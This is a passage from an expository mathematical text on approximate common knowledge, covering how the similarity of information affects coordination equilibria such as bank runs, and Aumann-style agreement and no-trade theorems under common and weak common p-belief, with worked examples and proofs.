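| Ann sees good | 6 → 2 | 14 → 18 | 20 → 20 |

If we score the signals −1, 0 and 1, the correlation rises from 0.33 to 0.57. Before the change, it is an equilibrium for both people to withdraw on "bad" or "fair", because someone who sees "fair" believes with probability 16/30 that the other saw "bad" or "fair". After the change, that probability is 12/30, so this equilibrium disappears. In the largest run that remains, people withdraw only on "bad", and each person's chance of withdrawing falls from 60% to 30%.

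The correlation rose mainly because "bad" signals now coincide more often. But someone who sees "fair" now thinks the other is more likely to have seen "good", and whether the run can spread depends on the belief of the person who sees "fair".

Basak and colleagues propose an order based on such conditional beliefs, which they name "concentration along the diagonal". One information structure is more similar than another if each signal is as common as before and, for every signal s, two things hold:

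- Someone who sees s gives at least as high a probability to another person having seen s.
- They give no higher a probability to another person having seen any particular different signal.

The change in the table violates the second condition for "fair".

They consider games where each person's payoffs depend on their own signal and the gain from acting rises linearly with the number of others who act. They prove that information becomes more similar in this order if and only if, in every such game, each symmetric equilibrium without randomising remains an equilibrium. Suppose people act when their signal is in some set K and stay out otherwise. If information becomes more similar, anyone with a signal in K finds it at least as likely as before that another person's signal is in K too, so they still want to act. Anyone with a signal outside K finds it at least as likely as before that others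 will stay out, so they still want to stay out.

Conversely, suppose someone who sees s comes to think a different signal s′ more likely. Let K be the set of all signals except s′. This person now gives K a lower probability, so we can choose payoffs for which acting on K was just worthwhile before the change but not after it.

The first half of the argument also applies to p-evident events. If the event that two people's signals are both in K is p-evident, it stays p-evident when their information becomes more similar. Greater similarity therefore never shrinks the common p-belief of an event such as "neither of us has seen 'bad'". The similarity order does not apply to Morris's two versions of the number example, because each person's own information also differs between them.

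When everyone's payoffs depend on the same unknown state, Basak and colleagues use a weaker order that also counts nearby signals as similar. They prove a corresponding result for equilibria in which people act either on all signals above some cut-off or on all signals below it.

A larger set of equilibria can make people better or worse off. Greater similarity allows both larger and smaller bank runs, so a regulator who expects the largest possible run wants less similarity, and one who expects the smallest wants more. In congestion games, where people prefer to do what others avoid, greater similarity shrinks the set of symmetric equilibria.

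Awaya and Krishna found in a 2025 paper, cited by Basak and colleagues, that signals that depend more on each other within a period can obstruct common learning over many periods. Where Frick and colleagues' theorem applies, such effects become negligible once people have seen enough signals.

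## Agreement and trade under approximate common knowledge

Common knowledge determines when people can act together, and it also limits how far they can disagree. Aumann proved in his 1976 paper that if two people have a common prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two people have quite different information.

To prove this, let X be the event and suppose it is common knowledge that Ann gives it probability r₁ and Bob gives it r₂. They then assign these probabilities at every state in M, the cell of the meet that contains the actual state. M is a union of Ann's cells, and X has probability r₁ in each of them, so P(X|M) = r₁. M is also a union of Bob's cells, so P(X|M) = r₂, and therefore r₁ = r₂.

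Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. In the example of the four letters, let X be the event that the letter is W or Z. Ann gives X probability 1/2 whatever she hears. Bob gives it 1/3 if he hears "not Z" and 1 if he hears "Z". When the letter is W, each knows the other's probability, yet they disagree. But Bob does not know that Ann knows his probability, because he cannot rule out Y, and if the letter were Y, Ann would not know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

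Aumann also described how conversation can bring people to agree. Suppose Ann and Bob consider every bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. Ann gets heads, so she puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while Bob gets tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can infer the other's result, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other has tossed the coin, a probability of 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or three heads in four. One exchange may then not be enough, but Aumann's result implies that they will keep revising and exchanging their probabilities until the two are equal.

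### Nearly common knowledge of each other's probabilities

Monderer and Samet proved in 1989 that if two people's probabilities for an event are common p-belief at some state, they differ by at most 2(1−p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved the bound to 1−p. His proof replaces the cell M with two events that largely overlap:

1. Let C be the event that Ann gives X probability r₁ and Bob gives it r₂. If C is common p-belief, there is a p-evident event F throughout which both p-believe C. Let F₁ be the event that Ann p-believes F, and F₂ the event that Bob does.
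2. F lies inside both F₁ and F₂. In each of her cells in F₁, Ann gives F, and therefore F₂, a probability of at least p. Averaging over these cells gives P(F₂|F₁) ≥ p. Likewise, P(F₁|F₂) ≥ p.
3. Each of Ann's cells in F₁ contains a state of F, where she p-believes C. Her probability for X must therefore be r₁ throughout F₁, so P(X|F₁) = r₁. Likewise, P(X|F₂) = r₂.
4. Let a be the probability of X given F₁ ∩ F₂. This overlap makes up at least a share p of F₁, and X has some probability between 0 and 1 in the rest. So r₁ lies between pa and pa + (1−p). The same is true of r₂, and this range has length 1−p.

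If we instead added the maximum distances of r₁ and r₂ from a, we would get the weaker bound 2(1−p). This is at least 1 when p is 1/2 or lower, so it rules nothing out, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Neeman's bound, 1−p, is below 1 for every positive p. In the example of the letters, Ann's and Bob's probabilities are common 2/3-belief when the letter is W. Neeman's bound allows them to differ by at most 1/3, and they differ by 1/6.

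Neeman gives a three-state example to show that no better bound holds in general. For p = 0.9, the example is equivalent to drawing one ticket at random from one red, nine white and one blue. Ann learns only whether the ticket is blue, and Bob learns only whether it is red. Let X be the event that the ticket is not blue. If the ticket is white, Ann gives X probability 1 and Bob gives it 9/10, a difference of exactly 0.1. Each also gives probability 9/10 to the ticket being white, so the event that it is white is 0.9-evident, and their probabilities for X are common 0.9-belief. Changing the number of white tickets gives similar examples for other values of p.

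### Weak common p-belief

Step 2 of the proof turns Ann's beliefs in separate cells into a single average over F₁, and the rest of the argument uses only that average. The proof therefore still works if she gives F₂ a low probability in some of these cells, as long as she gives it a high enough probability in the others. John Geanakoplos used this observation in 1994 to extend the agreement result to a weaker notion, which Morris calls weak common p-belief.

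An event E is weak common p-belief at a state if it is common p-belief there given people's actual information, or would be if they ignored some of it. Ignoring information means merging some of one's cells. We do not have to try every way of merging them, because Morris gives a test that uses only conditional probabilities. E is weak common p-belief at ω exactly when ω lies in some events F₁ and F₂ such that Ann can always tell whether F₁ holds, Bob can always tell whether F₂ holds, and

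P(F₂|F₁), P(F₁|F₂), P(E|F₁) and P(E|F₂) are all at least p.

If two such events exist, let Ann attend only to whether F₁ holds, and Bob only to whether F₂ holds. Then F₁ ∩ F₂ is p-evident, and both p-believe E at every state in it. Conversely, if E is common p-belief after some merging of cells, we can construct F₁ and F₂ from the merged cells as in Neeman's proof.

If F₁ and F₂ are both the whole state space, the test requires only that E have a prior probability of at least p, so any event that probable is weak common p-belief at every state. Overlapping messages can destroy common p-belief in a very probable event, but extra information can never reduce weak common p-belief, because people can always ignore it.

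### Gains from trade

Suppose an asset has an unknown value between 0 and 1. Let T be the event that Ann expects it to be worth at least q₁ and Bob expects it to be worth at most q₂. When q₁ is above q₂, both expect to gain if Bob sells to Ann at a price between the two. Morris proved that if T is weak common p-belief at any state, the total gain q₁ − q₂ is at most 2(1−p). The same limit applies to the difference between two people's expectations when those expectations are weak common p-belief.

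To see why, take events F₁ and F₂ that pass the test for T. Let G₁ be the part of F₁ where Ann expects at least q₁, and G₂ the part of F₂ where Bob expects at most q₂. At most a share 1−p of F₁ lies outside F₂, and at most the same share lies outside T. So at least a share 2p−1 of F₁ lies in both G₁ and G₂, which gives P(G₂|G₁) ≥ 2p−1. By symmetry, P(G₁|G₂) ≥ 2p−1. Step 4 of Neeman's proof, with 2p−1 in place of p, then gives q₁ − q₂ ≤ 2(1−p). Morris assumes in his proof that F₁ and F₂ lie inside the two people's parts of T. This is not always possible, but his bound still holds.

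Neeman's tighter bound of 1−p holds when T is common p-belief, but it can fail when T is only weak common p-belief. Suppose the state is a number from 1 to 14, each equally likely, and that x is 0 at 4 and 5 and 1 elsewhere. Ann's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {5} and the rest, and Bob's are {1, 4}, {2}, {3, 5} and the rest. Let T = {1, 3, 4}, the event that Ann's expectation of x is at least 0.9 and Bob's is at most 0.5. With F₁ = {1, 2, 3} and F₂ = {1, 2, 4}, all four probabilities in the test are 2/3. So T is weak common 2/3-belief when the number is 1, but the gain is 0.4, which exceeds the bound of 1/3.

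If the asset is worth at most $100, weak common 0.99-belief limits the total expected gain from trade to $2, so transaction costs above $2 would prevent the trade. Morris applies this bound to traders who may be irrational. Neeman had observed that, with a common prior and risk-neutral traders, trade in equilibrium always requires some prior probability that somebody is irrational. Morris points out that this possibility does not by itself lead to trade. If rationality is weak common p-belief for p close enough to 1, even a small cost of accepting the trade prevents it.

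Morris also proved a partial converse. Suppose E is a finite simple event with positive probability, and is not weak common p-belief at any state. Then there is an asset with values between 0 and 1 that, at every state in E, Ann expects to be worth 1/2 + (1−p)/4 and Bob expects to be worth 1/2 − (1−p)/4, a gap of (1−p)/2. Morris finds the asset by linear programming, choosing its value at each state to make the disagreement as large as possible.

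In the eleven-ticket example, "the ticket is white" is weak common 0.9-belief when it holds, but is not weak common p-belief for any higher p. Consider an asset that pays 1 if the ticket is red, 0 if it is blue and 1/2 if it is white. When the ticket is white, Ann can rule out blue but not red, so she expects the asset to pay 0.55, while Bob can rule out red but not blue, so he expects 0.45. For p just above 0.9, the theorem guarantees a gap of almost 0.05 between their expectations, and here the gap is 0.1.

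### Why coordination needs the stronger notion

If Ann would expect an asset to be worth at least q₁ after either of two messages, she would also expect this if she couldn't tell them apart. Ignoring the difference between the messages therefore preserves the disagreement that the theorem limits. But it can change a decision to attack, because attacking can be a good idea given the merged information and a bad one after one of the messages.

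This happens in the example with three signals when a failed attack loses 9, which makes the threshold 0.9. The venture is viable if neither general sees "bad". Let F₁ be the event that Ann does not see "bad", and F₂ the event that Bob does not. Each has probability 75%, and both hold with probability 70%. So whenever the venture is viable, its viability is weak common belief at level 70/75, or about 0.93. If the generals could tell only "bad" from "not bad", they could attack together 70% of the time.

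But a general who has seen "fair" can't disregard it and won't attack, which leads a general who has seen "good" to hold back too, so at this threshold they never attack. According to Morris, this difference between common p-belief and iterated p-belief separates strategic interaction in general from the special problems of agreement and trade.

### Continuous information and noisy conversation

When signals vary continuously, the probability that someone's posterior has exactly a given value is usually zero, so the theorem should be stated for ranges of values. Pawlowitsch and colleagues use (δ, ε)-common knowledge for this. Suppose it is (δ, ε)-common knowledge that Ann's probability lies in one range and Bob's in another, and that 3δ + 2ε is at most 1. Then some number in her range and some number in his differ by at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ). With δ = ε = 0, the ranges must overlap. For instance,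 it can't be common knowledge that Ann's probability is between 0.2 and 0.4 and Bob's is between 0.5 and 0.6.

They also show how to convert their (δ, ε)-common knowledge into weak common p-belief and back, although each conversion loses precision. For example, weak common 0.9-belief becomes (δ, ε)-common knowledge with δ = ε = 1/9. Their theorem then allows a disagreement of up to 0.3, while Morris's theorem allows up to 0.2.

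Another of their results bounds the average difference between two people's estimates of an unknown quantity X, taken over all states instead of at a particular event. If each can predict the other's estimate with a mean squared error of at most ε, the mean squared difference between the estimates is at most 2√(ε Var(X)), where Var(X) is the variance of X. For example, if X has a standard deviation of 10 and each predicts the other's estimate with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1, the root-mean-square difference between the estimates is at most about 1.4. Pawlowitsch and colleagues apply results of this kind to people who exchange estimates over a noisy channel.

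### Which properties of belief the theorem uses

Pacuit and Yang ask how much of probability theory the approximate agreement theorem requires. They replace probabilities with plausibility measures, which give each event a value from a set with a highest and a lowest element. The values need not be numbers, and two values may not be comparable. If one event implies another, the first is at most as plausible as the second.

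This is too little structure for the theorem, which compares averages and differences. Pacuit and Yang therefore add an operation that behaves like addition for mutually exclusive events. They also require a form of averaging, in which an event whose plausibility lies between two values given each of several mutually exclusive events also has plausibility between those values given their union. With these assumptions, they show that the theorem holds for every choice of information partitions exactly when the plausibility measure has the following property. If A has plausibility at least d given B, and B has plausibility at least d given A, then every event's plausibility given A differs from its plausibility given B by at most the difference between the highest plausibility value and d. Step 4 of Neeman's proof establishes this for F₁ and F₂ in the case of probabilities.

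They give two sets of conditions, each of which guarantees the property for the events the theorem needs. The first uses an operation like multiplication. The plausibility of a narrow event given a wide one is the product of the narrow event's plausibility given an event in between and that middle event's plausibility given the wide one. The second needs no such operation but requires certain plausibilities to be comparable. Neither set of conditions implies the other. For example, if an event's plausibility is a pair of probabilities from two different priors, we can multiply the pairs, but (1/2, 1/2) and (1/4, 2/3) are not comparable, because the first pair has the higher first number and the second pair has the higher second number.

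The results cover several alternatives to ordinary probability, including lexicographic systems, in which a second distribution matters only when the first does not settle the question. Pacuit and Yang report that the theorem typically fails or becomes trivial for models of belief that do not meet the conditions.

### The common prior

All these agreement results require some link between people's priors. If Ann and Bob have no information about tomorrow's weather, and her prior probability of rain is 0.9 while his is 0.2, their disagreement can be common knowledge. Neeman's proof fails with different priors because P(X|F₁ ∩ F₂) no longer has a single value.

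Common p-belief depends only on the probabilities that people hold in their actual cells, wherever these come from. Weak common p-belief also depends on what they would believe if they merged some of those cells, and therefore on how probable they thought each cell was beforehand. The test for weak common p-belief uses a single prior to weigh both people's cells.

Aumann's theorem needs less than a common prior over all states. His proof compares probabilities only within one cell of the meet, so Ann and Bob may disagree about how probable that cell was. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) builds a theorem on this idea. The theorem assumes that Ann and Bob would have the same probabilities if they learned only the smallest event that contains the actual state and that both could learn. It also assumes that people are certain of their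 own probabilities, and that whatever a person is certain of is part of that person's information.

The last assumption matters when something happens that people had given probability 0. In an example from Yang and Brandenburger, the state is a, b, c or d, and Alice and Bob are both certain beforehand that it is d, but it is b. Alice learns that it is b or c and becomes certain of b, while Bob learns that it is not d and becomes certain of c. They have a common prior, but conditioning on an event of probability 0 does not determine what they should believe next. It is then common 1-belief that Alice gives b probability 1 and Bob gives it 0.

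People with a common prior may also fail to agree if they don't know that they share one. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his statement of the theorem omits. Two of them are that people have common knowledge both of which prior they share and that everyone updates it by conditioning.

Lipman (2003) showed that the infinite hierarchy of people's beliefs, including their beliefs about everyone's beliefs and so on, determines whether those beliefs fit a common prior, while finitely many levels determine almost nothing about it. If people's priors differ but give positive probability to the same states, then for any finite number of levels, some model with a common prior produces the same beliefs up to that level. So even if we observed that two people disagree, that each knows it, and that each knows the other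 knows it, we could not conclude that their priors differ.

Aumann did not think that persistent disagreement between people who respect each other was conclusive evidence against the common prior. Such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in judging probabilities, like those the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described. Tversky suggested to him that people may also disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think.
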